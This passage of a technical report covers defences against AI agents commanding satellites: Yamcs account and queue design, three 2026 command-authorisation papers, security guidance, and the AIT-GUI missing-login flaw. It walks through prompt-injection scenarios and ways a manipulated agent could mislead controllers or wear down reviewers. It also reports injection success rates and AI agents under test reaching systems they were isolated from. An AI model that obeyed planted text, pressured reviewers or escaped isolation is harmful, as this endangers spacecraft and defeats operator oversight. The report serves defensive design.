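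A connector for drones has a safer default. *MAVProxy MCP module*, by the developer davidbitton, describes software that lets an AI agent query a vehicle running the ArduPilot autopilot but issue guidance commands only if the user opts in. A user who only wants help with telemetry therefore doesn't grant command authority by accident.

### Why alarm and link tools are privileged

An agent can endanger a satellite without sending it any commands. In the solar panel scenario, an alert prompted the operator to start the diagnosis. If the agent had been able to shelve (temporarily suspend) that alert, the battery could have kept draining unnoticed. Acknowledging an alarm is less drastic, but colleagues may then assume that somebody is already dealing with the problem.

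Glama gives the description of the alarm-clearing tool a C grade. The description, "Clear a specific alarm", does not mention side effects or the permissions the tool needs. An AI model choosing between tools would have little indication that this one can hide a fault from the control team.

Yamcs exchanges data with antennas and other equipment through connections called links. According to Yamcs' *Command Processing*, a command fails with the error "no link available" if every suitable link is disabled or does not accept it. If an agent disabled the command links just before a ten-minute pass, the operator could lose the whole pass. Disabling a telemetry link would stop new readings from arriving. Enabling a link can also be dangerous, for example if engineers have disconnected the real satellite while they practise on the control system.

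Yamcs treats these actions as privileged. Yamcs' *System Privileges* lists separate rights for reading and controlling alarms, and does the same for links. The connector's settings are coarser, because its alarm group includes tools for both reading and controlling alarms. A user who leaves the group on so that the assistant can read alarms also gives it the tools to suppress them, and only the privileges of the assistant's Yamcs account can then stop it from using them.

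File storage needs the same care. A typical Yamcs installation keeps displays and command stacks (prepared lists of commands) in storage areas called buckets. An agent that can upload files there might alter a stack that a controller later runs from their own account. It could also change a display so that a healthy reading appears under the name of a failing unit. Both are inferences from how Yamcs stores these files, and nobody has reported either attack.

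### Splitting the agent's account

Yamcs already has most of what an operator would need to separate proposing commands from sending them. The design below uses the load-shedding task from the DLR scenario. It is based on the Yamcs documentation, and Campanelli and Hiebl did not test it.

The operator must first make sure that Yamcs requires a login. Yamcs' *Configuration* explains that authentication is off if the security configuration file is missing. Everyone then uses a built-in guest account, which has superuser powers according to GitLab's *Advisories for Maven/Org.yamcs/Yamcs-Core package*. Separate accounts provide no protection on such a server, because the agent doesn't need to log in.

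With authentication on, the operator replaces the agent's single account with three:

| Account | Who uses it | Yamcs privileges |
|---|---|---|
| agent-read | All three agents, to look things up | Read parameters, alarms, link states, command history and the mission database |
| agent-propose | The procedure agent, to submit proposals | Issue one named command |
| sender | A controller, or a program with fixed rules and no language model | Control the command queues |

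The operator should not give the agent the sample "Operator" role from the Yamcs documentation. That role can issue every command, control the queues and alarms, and modify the command history. An agent with this role could release its own proposals and then alter the record of its actions.

Yamcs's *Object Privileges* lists the right to issue a specific command. Permission for the general switch command would be too broad, because it would let the agent switch off anything on board. Yamcs's checks on telemetry cannot yet take a command's values into account, so they cannot allow switch 3 while forbidding switch 0. But the operator can add a command to the mission database that inherits from the general one and fixes its values. For example, the operator can define "shed load X" as switch 3, state 0, and permit the agent to issue only that command.

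The next step is to hold the agent's commands in a queue. Yamcs' *Commanding* describes queues with three states. An enabled queue releases commands immediately, a blocked queue holds them for manual release, and a disabled queue rejects them. Queues can select commands by user, group, name or significance, a label for how serious a command is. The significance levels, in increasing order, are none, watch, warning, distress, critical and severe. According to the manual, the server enforces nothing else based on this label, so it restricts commands only if a queue is configured to use it.

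A suitable queue file could look like this:

```yaml
agent-refused:
  state: disabled
  users: [agent-propose]
  minLevel: distress
agent-proposals:
  state: blocked
  users: [agent-propose]
supervised:
  state: blocked
  minLevel: critical
controllers:
  state: enabled
  groups: [controllers]
default:
  state: blocked
```

Yamcs checks the queues from top to bottom and uses the first one that matches. It rejects the agent's commands if they are marked distress or higher, and holds the rest for release. Critical and severe commands from people also wait for release, while their routine commands go through immediately.

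The last queue protects against a misspelling of the agent's account name in the file. Commands that match no other queue go to the default one, which is normally enabled, so a misspelling would otherwise let the agent's commands bypass the proposal queue and be sent immediately. The documentation's example could also let the agent's commands through. It holds only commands marked critical or higher, and commands have no significance level by default, so it would hold none in a mission that has never labelled its commands.

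Without the explicit "blocked" settings, Yamcs restores a queue's last state when it restarts, including any temporary change that a controller forgot to reverse.

Finally, the operator can add a telemetry condition to "shed load X", for example that the battery voltage is below 24.0 volts. Yamcs checks this condition when the sender releases the command, not when the agent proposes it. If the solar panel has recovered by then and recharged the battery, the command fails. Users with the "CommandOptions" privilege can disable such conditions, so neither agent account should have it.

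This arrangement also works with the published connector, without any change to its code. The operator can run one copy with the reading account and another with the proposing account. When an assistant sends a command through the second copy, Yamcs puts the command in the blocked queue.

### What a manipulated agent could still do

Suppose someone has planted text in the knowledge base to make the agent switch off the satellite's radio, which is on switch 0. With one powerful account and no check in the code, the agent could send the command.

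In the split design, the agent can still use its reading account to mislead people. It can omit the battery problem from its summary, though the alarm stays visible in Yamcs because the agent cannot shelve it. It can also report that the radio is draining the battery and recommend switching the radio off. A controller who believes this may send the command from her own account, which has wider privileges and doesn't use the agent's queues. If the mission has marked the switch command as critical, it waits in the supervised queue, where a colleague can question it. An attacker who feeds the agent false telemetry could produce the same bad advice without planting any text.

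The proposing account cannot submit the radio command, because Yamcs checks privileges before it queues a command and rejects this one immediately. The agent can still propose "shed load X" at the wrong time. Load X might be a heater that can safely be off in sunlight but must protect the propellant lines in the Earth's shadow. The voltage condition would not prevent this if the battery happened to be low at the time. The agent could also submit the same proposal hundreds of times, until the reviewer stops reading carefully, or make no proposal when the battery needs one.

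The agent has no login for the sender account, but it can try to influence whoever uses that account. A human reviewer may accept a persuasive reason without checking the command. The reviewer may also agree to enable the whole queue to save time, which would release every waiting proposal and let later ones through. Yamcs' *Accept Command* describes a separate request that releases a single command, which the sender should use instead.

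A program with fixed rules cannot be persuaded, but it would still release any harmful command that satisfies its rules, and an agent that receives an answer to each proposal could learn what the rules allow. Replacing the program with a second language model would bring back the original problem, because planted text could reach that model in a proposal's comment. In some published designs, the gate also signs an authorisation for one exact command.

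### When the separation itself fails

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that AI agents under test had reached systems they were meant to be isolated from. The sender's password should therefore not be on a machine that the agent can use, even in a file the agent has no reason to open. In the NOS3 experiment, the agents could run on the same computer as the simulator and Yamcs. That is reasonable for a simulation, but a mission should put the agent on a separate machine that can make only the few kinds of request the agent needs.

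Separate accounts also depend on Yamcs checking privileges correctly. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-55521* (2026), published in August, describes a flaw that let any logged-in user change the state of a command link without the privilege to control links. The affected functions manage COP-1, the procedure that keeps command frames in order and retransmits lost ones. A manipulated agent with only the reading account could have used the flaw to disrupt commanding. The flaw had a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, and Yamcs fixed it in versions 5.12.8 and 5.13.2.

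The same versions fixed a flaw in the export of telemetry packets. NIST's *CVE-2026-55548 Detail* explains that Yamcs did not check permission to read packets when a request named no specific ones. According to GitLab, an account with no privileges could therefore copy the entire archive of raw telemetry. An agent restricted to a few battery readings could have done the same.

GitLab also lists flaws that let users with certain management privileges run their own programs on the Yamcs server. One of these privileges, control of archiving, is part of the sample "Operator" role. Someone who can run programs on the server may be able to bypass the queues, so an agent should not get management privileges just because they look unrelated to commanding.

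Operators can find some of these failures by logging in to a test server with each of the agent's accounts and trying the actions that Yamcs should refuse. The tests should include requests sent directly to Yamcs's programming interface, since an agent doesn't have to use the buttons on the screen. Operators should repeat the tests after every update.

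## Proposals that authorise commands outside the AI model

When an agent's commands are held in a queue, a person or program must decide whether to release them. Three papers from 2026 propose different ways to make that decision. One gives it to physics software and then to flight software or an operator, another to additional language models, and the third to a program that compares each action with a task the operator has signed. None of the three designs has commanded a satellite.

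### A physics check, then a decision by class

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Satellite Intelligence*, survey AI for satellites in low orbit, including onboard language models. They do not trust a model's own reasoning for tasks such as calculating an orbit or assessing a collision risk, where the answer has to obey physics. They think ordinary tool calling does not solve the problem, because the software accepts the model's proposal without checking whether it is physically possible.

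One proposal is a loop with three stages. The model proposes a sequence of actions. Deterministic tools, which always give the same output for the same input, check whether the spacecraft can carry it out. Flight software or ground operators then authorise the sequence according to safety classes people defined in advance, so the model cannot classify a command as harmless itself. For instance, a mission might let flight software authorise heater commands but require an operator to authorise thruster firings.

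In the second stage, Lin and colleagues would run the sequence on an isolated digital twin, much as JPL did with Claude's drive plans. If a manoeuvre would break a thermal limit or trajectory constraint, the simulator returns an error log and the model tries again. Each tool has stated limits and known side effects, and accepts only inputs in a strict format.

A physics check cannot show whether anyone wanted the command. For example, a satellite can point its camera at the wrong country without overheating. Authorisation therefore depends entirely on the safety classes, which cover types of command rather than individual commands. If flight software may authorise camera pointing, it may authorise pointing the camera anywhere. A manipulated model could also use the error logs to adjust a harmful proposal until it passes. Lin and colleagues recommend this loop of checking and revision in a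 survey but report no test of it.

### PHOENIX: language models approve the commands

*PHOENIX* (Islam and Moraliyage, 2026) proposes a system for CubeSats, which are small, cheap satellites. These are out of radio contact for about 85 minutes of every 96-minute orbit. A small language model on board would diagnose and repair faults between contacts. At each pass, the satellite would send a short health report listing the faults it has repaired, those it expects and the problems it needs the ground to solve.

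Six agents on the ground would process the report. Each is a copy of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned for its own job. Together they sort the problems by severity, look up the history, find the cause and write the commands. A Safety agent, trained on constraint tables and catalogues of failures, then validates the commands, and a Supervisor agent approves them.

PHOENIX is attractive for its speed, since a satellite contact lasts only 5 to 10 minutes. Islam and Moraliyage require both agents to agree because a wrong command could do irreversible damage. But the pipeline they describe has no human approval and no fixed rule between the Supervisor and the uplink, so PHOENIX has the sending level of authority.

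The satellite would apply repairs without approval from the ground, store each one, and reuse it when a new fault is similar enough to an old one. Islam and Moraliyage describe the store as holding repairs that worked, but their algorithm saves each repair immediately after applying it, without checking whether it worked. Software that followed the algorithm literally could repeat a wrong repair at every similar fault without running the model again, though a check would be easy to add.

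They have simulated the store of repairs on an ESA telemetry archive. After the first 30 days, about 62% of faults matched an earlier one. They have not yet trained the onboard model or evaluated any commands from the ground agents, so there is no evidence of how often the Safety agent would stop a bad command.

### AuthGuard-R: the operator signs the task

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a hospital robot taking medicine to Nurse Station 101. On the way, its camera reads a printed notice that Station 101 is closed and packages should go to Station 103, and the language model changes the plan. A safety check accepts the new route because it involves no collision or excessive speed, although nobody with authority changed the destination. The paper calls this safety-compliant mission hijacking.

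One design for robots treats the AI model as an untrusted source of proposals. Before the robot starts, software turns the operator's request into a structured mission. The mission specifies the robot, the permitted actions, objects and regions, numerical limits, conditions on the robot's state, an expiry time and the approvals required. A language model may help fill in these fields, but fixed software checks them and the operator confirms them.

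The system then signs the mission with the operator's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and that nothing has changed since:

σ = Sign(H(tag ‖ Encode(M)))

Here M is the mission, and Encode turns it into bytes so that the same mission always gives the same bytes. H is a hash function, which computes a short fingerprint of its input. The tag is a label that prevents anyone from using the signature σ in a different protocol. The model can read the task, but any change to the signed mission invalidates the signature.

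Language models express actions in many forms, such as program code or free text. A component called the normaliser converts them all into one fixed format, with fields for the type of action, the object, the start, the destination, numerical values, the tool and the source of the information. It rejects an action with a missing or ambiguous field instead of inferring the value. "Station 103" on the printed notice keeps its source label as camera text, which cannot change a destination. The authorisation gate then compares the action with the mission, and every check has to succeed.

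Each mission also contains a nonce, a number that the system uses only once, and the gate keeps a register of missions that are active, completed, revoked or expired. The register lets the gate detect when an attacker has recorded a signed mission and submitted it again after the robot finished the job. Checking the signature would not detect this, because the signature would still be valid. The register has to survive crashes, because restoring an old backup could make a completed mission active again.

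Riskier actions need more approvals. In a threshold scheme, an approval is valid only when a minimum number of authorised people have contributed, for example two out of three. The approval covers the exact action, the mission, a summary of the robot's state, an expiry time and a counter. A supervisor who lets the robot into one restricted room does not give it access to the others.

A separate safety gate judges whether the action is physically acceptable. The robot carries out action a in state s at time t only if both gates accept it:

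Exec(s, a, t) = G_A(s, a, t) ∧ G_S(s, a)

Chepuri and Srivastava describe an authorisation gate and a safety gate. They prove that if the authorisation gate checks missions correctly, an attacker can get an unauthorised action past it only by forging a signature or finding two missions with the same fingerprint. Both are infeasible with sound cryptography.

That proof depends on trusting the software that builds missions, the normaliser, the key store, both gates, the register, the clock, the emergency controller and the estimator that reports the robot's state. If the estimator reports that the robot is in Room 101 when it is in Room 103, the gate may approve an action in the wrong room. The proof also does not protect against an operator who signs a bad mission.

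### What the AuthGuard-R tests measured

Chepuri and Srivastava first wrote eleven unauthorised actions, all designed to be physically safe, and seven legitimate ones. The safety gate alone accepted all eighteen. With both gates in place, the system rejected the eleven and accepted the seven. Seven is a small sample for judging how often the gate would obstruct normal work. A gate that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate actions would still accept seven in a row about 13% of the time.

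Two language models then planned missions while reading planted text, for example in a camera reading or an audio transcript. The planted text came from fixed templates in half the trials, and in the other half another model rewrote it in response to the planner's answers.

| Planner | Planted text | Unauthorised proposals | Rejected by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed templates | 11 of 60 | 11 |
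| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Adaptive | 12 of 60 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed templates | 50 of 60 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Adaptive | 36 of 60 | 36 |

The gate rejected all 109 unauthorised proposals from the 240 trials. Chepuri and Srivastava counted a proposal as unauthorised only if it changed a protected field of the mission, and the gate compares those same fields. The result therefore shows that the gate enforces its policy, which is worth testing because such programs have bugs, but it does not measure protection against attacks that the policy leaves out.

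In one early run, a robot was supposed to return to base only when its battery was low, but the mission omitted that condition, so the gate accepted an unjustified return. After Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition and replayed the action, the gate rejected it. All the tests ran in software that handled symbolic actions, without a simulator or a physical robot.

With fixed templates, the Claude planner followed the planted text in 18% of trials and the Qwen planner in 83%. An operator who relies on the model's own resistance could lose most of it by switching models. This matters for DLR's agent, which could run on Qwen2.5 and whose confirmation step may be enforced only by the prompt.

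### What a satellite would need instead

Adapting AuthGuard-R to satellites would involve some simple substitutions. The mission would name a spacecraft instead of a robot, and switches, instruments and memory areas instead of packages and rooms. Timing is harder to adapt because the robot's gate checks an action against the robot's present state, whereas a gate on the ground would have to rely on telemetry that may be hours old. A time-tagged command will also run later, when the satellite's state may be quite different.

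The gate therefore has to predict the state at the time of execution, and the spacecraft should check the most important conditions again before it acts. Lin and colleagues point out that orbit data becomes invalid as soon as a satellite manoeuvres, and want every item of evidence to have a time stamp. They also propose version numbers for plans shared between satellite and ground, which a gate could use to reject a command that the model based on an outdated plan.

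Radio frames sometimes get lost, which complicates the single-use numbers. If the ground gate marks a command as used on release, it will reject a legitimate attempt to resend it. If the spacecraft keeps the register instead, the ground can resend the same authorised command and the spacecraft will execute it only once. However, this requires flight software that can check authorisations, and adding it to a satellite already in orbit would require a risky software upload.

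AuthGuard-R also assumes that nobody can insert commands after the gate. On a satellite mission, the path after a ground gate includes an antenna, perhaps a rented one, and the radio link, so the design still needs frame authentication. The gate should also decode the finished packet and compare it with the approved action. Otherwise, a wrong entry in the command database could turn an approved command into a different one after the check.

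Refusing a command is also riskier in orbit, because a satellite keeps moving, cooling and using power, while a robot without approved commands can usually stand still. Chepuri and Srivastava allow a few pre-authorised emergency actions, such as stopping or returning to a safe position. For a satellite, these could include turning its solar panels to the sun and switching off non-essential equipment. An avoidance manoeuvre would need its own tightly limited authorisation, signed before the pass.

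### Two gates and one battery

A hypothetical small satellite illustrates which commands each gate stops. Lin and colleagues say that a typical low orbit takes 90 minutes, including about 30 minutes in the Earth's shadow. Suppose that the satellite's battery holds 100 watt-hours (Wh) and its basic functions use 40 watts. Each period in shadow then uses about 20 Wh.

The operator signs a plan for one orbit. It permits heater 2 for up to 20 minutes, an infrared camera for up to 30 minutes and a high-power transmitter for up to 15 minutes. Each uses 10 Wh, and for simplicity they all run in shadow. The plan does not include the thrusters.

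The safety gate takes the latest charge reading, subtracts the basic consumption and the energy for the proposed command, and rejects the command if less than 50 Wh would remain. It also checks that a thruster firing stays within the satellite's physical limits.

| Proposal | Charge before shadow | Charge after shadow | Authorisation gate | Safety gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater 2 on for 20 minutes | 90 Wh | 60 Wh | Accepts | Accepts |
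| Fire a thruster for 5 seconds | 90 Wh | About 70 Wh | Rejects | Would accept |
| Heater 2 on for 20 minutes | 75 Wh | 45 Wh | Accepts | Rejects |
| Heater, camera and transmitter, checked separately | 85 Wh | 35 Wh | Accepts all three | Accepts all three |

The first heater command is in the plan and leaves enough charge, so the satellite receives it.

The AI then reads a collision warning that an attacker has planted and proposes a thruster firing. The satellite has enough power and propellant, and the firing breaks no physical limit, so the safety gate would let it through. The authorisation gate rejects it because the signed plan contains no thruster command. If such a warning were genuine, the operator could sign a new plan.

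On another orbit, the satellite enters the shadow with only 75 Wh in its battery. The heater command is still authorised, but it would leave 45 Wh, so the safety gate rejects it. The operator could not have known the exact charge when signing the plan.

In the last case, the commands pass both gates. The AI proposes turning on the heater, camera and transmitter within a minute of one another. Each alone would leave 55 Wh, and the charge reading hardly changes between the checks, but together they leave 35 Wh. If the satellite is built to shut down non-essential equipment at 40 Wh, the operator loses the observations and has to spend time on recovery.

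Chepuri and Srivastava's proof does not rule out this outcome. They define a safe sequence as one in which each action is safe in the state where it occurs. If the safety model ignores the energy needed by commands that the gate has already approved, each action can meet this definition even though the actions together cause harm. The gate can prevent this by reserving that energy. After approving the heater command, it would count 55 Wh as remaining, calculate that the camera would reduce this to 45 Wh, and reject the camera command.

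A slower sequence would defeat even the improved gate. Over many signed plans, the AI could propose enough permitted loads to bring the battery down to just above 50 Wh on each of the day's 16 orbits. Lin and colleagues cite capacity losses of up to 25% within about six months from repeated charging and discharging in low orbit, and say that prolonged overdraw speeds up the damage. To prevent this, someone would have to think of a limit on discharge over weeks and write it down.

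### Why a second language model is a weaker gate

Suppose an attacker alters PHOENIX's health report so that it describes a dangerous fault in a healthy radio and recommends switching the radio off. The Command agent writes the command. The Safety agent works from the same report, or from other agents' conclusions about it, and finds the command reasonable. The chance that both models fail is:

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first failed)

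If each model fails on 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, both fail on 1% of attacks. If the second model fails on every attack that gets past the first, both fail on 10% and the second adds no protection. Copies of one base model given the same input are probably closer to this latter case, though nobody has measured this for PHOENIX.

Using a model from another company as a reviewer may help less than hoped. In the AuthGuard-R trials with fixed templates, ten of Claude's eleven failures involved the wrong object and one involved an excessive numerical value. Qwen failed every trial in both categories. If Qwen had reviewed Claude's proposals and been misled by the same text, it would have approved all eleven. This is only a rough inference, because Chepuri and Srivastava tested the models as planners. A model told to look for planted text might do better.

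A loop that returns each rejected draft for another try gives the reviewing model more chances to accept a command wrongly. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, notes that engineers usually build randomness into language models, so the same input can produce different answers. If a reviewing model wrongly accepts a certain command 5% of the time, it has a 64% probability of accepting it at least once in 20 independent attempts.

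A fixed rule compares the proposed thruster command with the signed list. A planted sentence claiming that the operator has already approved the firing has no effect, because the rule checks only the command's fields. But false numbers can defeat a fixed rule. If telemetry shows 90 Wh when the battery holds 75 Wh, the safety gate will accept the heater command every time, whereas a language model might detect that the battery voltage does not match the reported charge.

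Fixed rules also fail to cover conditions that nobody wrote into them, such as the robot's low battery or the combined load on the satellite's battery. They can let through a permitted command that makes no sense, like heating a component that is already warm.

This suggests instead giving a second model the power to reject a command or call an operator, but not to approve anything. If planted text manipulated it, the fixed gates would still apply. An attacker might instead cause it to reject good commands, so operators would need a way to overrule it.

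### Official requirements and guidance

SPARTA, the Aerospace Corporation's public catalogue of attacks on spacecraft and defences against them, includes this control: "Separate user functionality, including user interface services, from system management functionality." In a control centre, this would keep an AI assistant's chat window separate from account settings and the gate's rules. The control would not necessarily separate drafting a command from sending it, since both can count as user functions.

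According to SPARTA's text on authentication, authentication "does not by itself authorize a command", and the system that accepts commands must also enforce authorisation. AuthGuard-R enforces authorisation for each action. The classes that Lin and colleagues propose do so more coarsely, and PHOENIX leaves authorisation to its agents' trained judgement.

For systems that can command a spacecraft, SPARTA also has a two-person rule, which requires "the continuous presence of two separately authorized individuals". An earlier edition, SPARTA's *Two-Person Rule* (2022), assigns the measure to the ground segment. PHOENIX has two approving agents rather than two individuals, and one false report can mislead both agents. Threshold approval in AuthGuard-R is closer to the rule because different people hold the keys, although they need not be continuously present.

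A large fleet could hardly apply the two-person rule to every command. SPARTA's *AC-3(2)* requires dual authorisation only for "privileged commands", which each organisation defines for itself. Commands that are hard to reverse, such as thruster firings, would be obvious candidates. An older SPARTA requirement calls for multi-factor authorisation, for example by two people, of new or changed command sequences stored on board. This would also apply to an AI-written schedule that will run while the satellite is out of contact.

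Other requirements in SPARTA apply to the spacecraft itself, which must isolate mission-critical functions from the rest and give each process only the access it needs. PHOENIX's onboard model could switch off loads and change how the satellite controls its attitude, both of which are mission-critical. To satisfy these requirements, a designer would have to limit the model to specific repairs and have fixed flight software enforce the limits.

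*Satellite Ground Segment* (Lightman, Suloway and Brule, 2022), or IR 8401, is a profile for commercial ground segments from the American standards institute NIST. Its use is voluntary, and it is not intended as a compliance checklist. It covers "any system, network, or capability that interacts with a satellite bus or payload" to query or command it. The bus supplies the satellite's power, control and communications, and the payload is the equipment that does the mission's work. An AI agent with a command tool clearly falls within this scope, although the profile appeared only a month after ChatGPT's release.

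The profile's aims include protecting ground systems through access control and responding to manipulated commands or telemetry. Lightman and colleagues note that tight limits on size, weight and power can make some security measures impractical on a satellite, so the ground segment may have to provide that protection instead. This supports putting a command gate on the ground, at least for satellites already in orbit.

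A payload control centre may belong to a different organisation from the one that flies the satellite. When it does, a gate should accept the payload team's signature only for commands to that team's own instrument.

The guidance from CISA and its partners covers operational technology, meaning computer systems that control physical equipment. Its examples include dams, wastewater plants and traffic, and satellite control is similar. The agencies observe that predictive machine learning typically runs close to the equipment, while language models typically run on business networks, possibly with exported data. An agent that can command a satellite is well outside this arrangement, which the agencies describe but do not require. They also list prompt injection among the risks of AI in such systems.

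The guidance's fourth principle is "Embed Oversight and Failsafe Practices Into AI and AI-Enabled OT Systems". All three designs include some form of oversight. PHOENIX has the weakest failsafe on the ground, because the models that might be at fault also make the final decision. AuthGuard-R rejects ordinary actions when its own checks fail and keeps a separate set of emergency actions, which is the better starting point for a satellite.

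CISA and its partners also warn that people who rely too much on AI can overlook safety-critical information that the AI missed, and can lose the skill to operate equipment without AI. PHOENIX would make the first problem worse, because the satellite would send a health report in place of its full telemetry. Operators who doubted the report would have little else to check it against.

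## A command console without a login: the AIT-GUI flaw of 2026

A command gate protects a spacecraft only if every command has to pass through it. In August 2026, the security company Cycode disclosed that AIT-GUI, a web console from NASA's JPL, forwarded commands from anyone who could reach it. The flaw did not involve an AI agent, but an AI assistant on a controller's computer can also reach such a console and would not need a password to send commands.

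### What the console did not check

AIT-GUI is the command console of the AMMOS Instrument Toolkit (AIT), free software for missions that lack the money or staff to write their own ground system. NASA JPL developed the toolkit from tools for several International Space Station missions. The toolkit handles commands, telemetry and prepared command sequences for instruments and CubeSats. The console runs as a small web server, and the controller opens it in a browser. When the controller submits a command, the browser sends a request to the server, which passes the command to the rest of the ground software.

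Up to version 2.5.1, the console had no login or permission checks. Cycode's *When the NASA Ground Station Has No Lock on the Door* explains that a stranger could therefore send commands, start command sequences and run scripts on the server. The functions for scripts and sequences also accepted files from outside their intended folders. Another function in the same source file had a correct check for this, but nobody had added it to these two.

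The console also accepted requests triggered by other websites. A web page can make a visitor's browser submit a form to any address the browser can reach, including a program on the visitor's own computer. A controller who opened a hostile page could have sent a command without knowing. This attack is called cross-site request forgery, and web developers usually prevent it by requiring a secret value that only their own pages contain. A firewall does not stop it, because the controller's browser is already behind the firewall.

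Operators could configure the console to accept connections only from the computer it ran on. The server read this setting but did not apply it, so an operator who had restricted the console could still have it open to the whole local network without realising it.

The component that connects AIT to the Deep Space Network had the same problem. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-60113 Detail*, anyone on its local network could use seven of its functions without a login until version 2.2.2. The developers may have assumed that only trusted people would be on that network.

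### Two records and a partial fix

The first public record of the flaw was CVE-2026-60112, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. OSV's *CVE-2026-60112* (2026) dates the record to 29 July. The advisory behind it, VulnCheck's *AIT-GUI < 2.5.1 Missing Authentication via Sessions.create()*, credits Saidakbarxon Maxsudxonov with the discovery. According to the advisory, the console gave anyone who asked a session, the temporary pass a web server normally gives a browser after login. Both pages list version 2.5.1 as the fix.

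Cycode researcher Yuval Elbar published his findings on 18 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NASA Ground Control Software Flaw Enables Unauthenticated Commands*. His advisory gives the flaw a severity of 9.4, lists 2.5.1 among the vulnerable versions and identifies 2.5.2 as the fix. The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE updated its entry, *CVE-2026-60112* (2026), that same day, but still listed only versions before 2.5.1 as vulnerable. An operator who relied on that entry could have kept using 2.5.1, believing it was safe.

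Version 2.5.2, released on 12 August, made two main changes. The server now applies the address setting, which by default restricts it to the local computer. It also checks requests that change something by comparing the Origin or Referer header, where a browser gives the site a request came from, with the console's own address.

Neither change adds a login. *NASA Software AIT-GUI Allowed Spacecraft Commands Without any Login* reports that The Hacker News, a security news site, reviewed the source code and found that the console still gave anyone a valid session and accepted commands from anyone who had one. RBC-Ukraine's *Хакеры могли управлять космическими аппаратами NASA из-за критической уязвимости* also describes the fix as partial.

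NASA disagrees, and says in a statement that it has "fully addressed this issue in version 2.5.2". Fadelli (2026) added the statement to her article, *NASA Ground-Control Software Flaw Could Allow Unauthorized Spacecraft Commands*, on 21 August. The default settings now block commands from strangers on the network and from hostile websites, so NASA's claim is defensible if "this issue" means those commands, but wrong if it means the missing login. The missing login matters as soon as a team wants to use the console from a second workstation, because opening it to the network again lets everyone on that network send commands. No later release seems to have added a login, so the team would have to put its own in front of the console.

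Some users may not have received even the partial fix. In August, the newest version on the Python Package Index, where Python users normally get software, was 2.4.1, released in July 2023.

AI helped with both the discovery and the repair. Cycode used AI-assisted code analysis to find suspicious code, and a person then confirmed each flaw with a working demonstration. Elbar's repair lists Claude Opus 4.8 as co-author and includes 18 tests for the flaw.

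### Whether a mission was exposed

None of this shows that anyone could have commanded a particular spacecraft. Neither advisory names a mission that uses AIT-GUI, and nobody has published evidence of an attack. The severity scores rate the flaw for any installation an attacker can reach, but do not measure how many teams run the console or what they connect it to.

To succeed, an attacker would have needed a mission running a vulnerable version, and either a network route to its console or a controller who opened a malicious web page. The console would also have needed a working connection to the spacecraft, and the attacker would have had to know a command that the spacecraft accepts. Halo Security's *AMMOS Instrument Toolkit GUI Missing Authentication Vulnerability* rates such consoles as much less likely than other software to be exposed to the internet, because teams typically run them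 on isolated networks. This is a vendor's estimate, not a count of installations.

*Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in NASA AMMOS AIT-GUI 2.5.0*, a separate report by ward0, shows that an attacker could have combined several weaknesses to run their own programs on an exposed server hosting the console. ward0 tested this on a private copy of the software and touched no NASA system. NASA's disclosure programme accepted the report and resolved the flaw.

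### An AI assistant on the controller's computer

After the update, the console accepts requests only from its own computer by default. This is safe only if every program on that computer is trustworthy. An AI assistant with tools is one of those programs, and it may act on text that a stranger wrote.

The header check does little to stop an assistant. It works against hostile websites because the browser fills in the header and the page cannot change it. But a program outside the browser writes its own headers and can put any address in them. An assistant that operates the browser does not need to forge a header, because it can use the console's own page as the controller would.

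| Source of the request | What version 2.5.2 does by default |
|---|---|
| Another computer on the network | Refuses the connection |
| A hostile page in the controller's browser | Rejects the request, because the header names another site |
| A program on the same computer | Has no reliable way to tell it from the controller |
| An AI assistant clicking in the console's page | Accepts the request as the controller's own |

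The inference therefore holds for version 2.5.2, but only for assistants with suitable tools. An assistant that can run programs, make web requests or control a browser can probably reach the console, even if its model runs in a distant data centre, because the tools run on the controller's computer. A chatbot that can only write text cannot reach it, nor can an assistant in a well-configured sandbox with its own isolated network.

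Prompt injection could bring back the website attack that the update was meant to stop. A hostile page can no longer send a command through the controller's browser, but it can still contain instructions for an AI assistant. If the controller asks her assistant to summarise the page, the assistant might follow those instructions and send the command itself. Nobody has reported such an attack on AIT-GUI.

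Some AI tools have had the same weakness as the console. GitLab's *GHSA-v3f4-w7r7-v3hm* (2026) describes how an older connection method in Uni-CLI, a program that gives AI assistants access to tools, accepted requests from any web page the user opened. Until version 0.225.2, a page could operate the tools directly, without deceiving the model. If one of those tools could make web requests, the page might have used it to reach a console on the same machine.

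### VisionSpace's findings in other mission control software

A login would have prevented the simplest attacks on AIT-GUI, but consoles that have one can still be vulnerable. At the Black Hat security conference in 2025, four researchers from the German company VisionSpace presented flaws in several widely available space programs. Olchawa, Starcik and colleagues, in *Burning, Trashing, Spacecraft Crashing*, list these for software used on the ground:

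| Software | Affected version | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenC3 COSMOS | 6.0.0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Yamcs | 5.8.6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Open MCT, NASA's telemetry display | 3.1.0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| AIT-Core, the library beneath AIT-GUI | 2.5.2 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

AIT-Core and AIT-GUI have separate version numbers, so the 2.5.2 in the table is not the repaired console.

The team demonstrated attacks on Yamcs and OpenC3 COSMOS that began with a phishing message to an operator. Both used cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs inside a page the user trusts. In Yamcs, the script could make requests as the operator, much like the forged requests in AIT-GUI. In OpenC3 COSMOS, it let the attacker run programs on the mission control server.

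The header check in AIT-GUI 2.5.2 would not stop a script of this kind, because the script's requests come from the console's own page. A login would not stop it either if the operator had already logged in. The command would go out under her name with all her privileges, which is a good reason to keep them narrow.

Olchawa and colleagues list the affected versions but not the fixed ones, so an operator has to look up each flaw separately. The identifiers for the Yamcs flaws date from 2023, and Yamcs has since reached version 5.13.2. A mission still running 5.8.6 is far behind, but an operator can't assume from a higher version number alone that all eight flaws were fixed. At least one AIT-Core flaw from 2024 still had no patch in August 2026. VisionSpace also examined software that runs on spacecraft, and CryptoLib, NASA's library for securing the radio link.

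### Named accounts and permissions that expire

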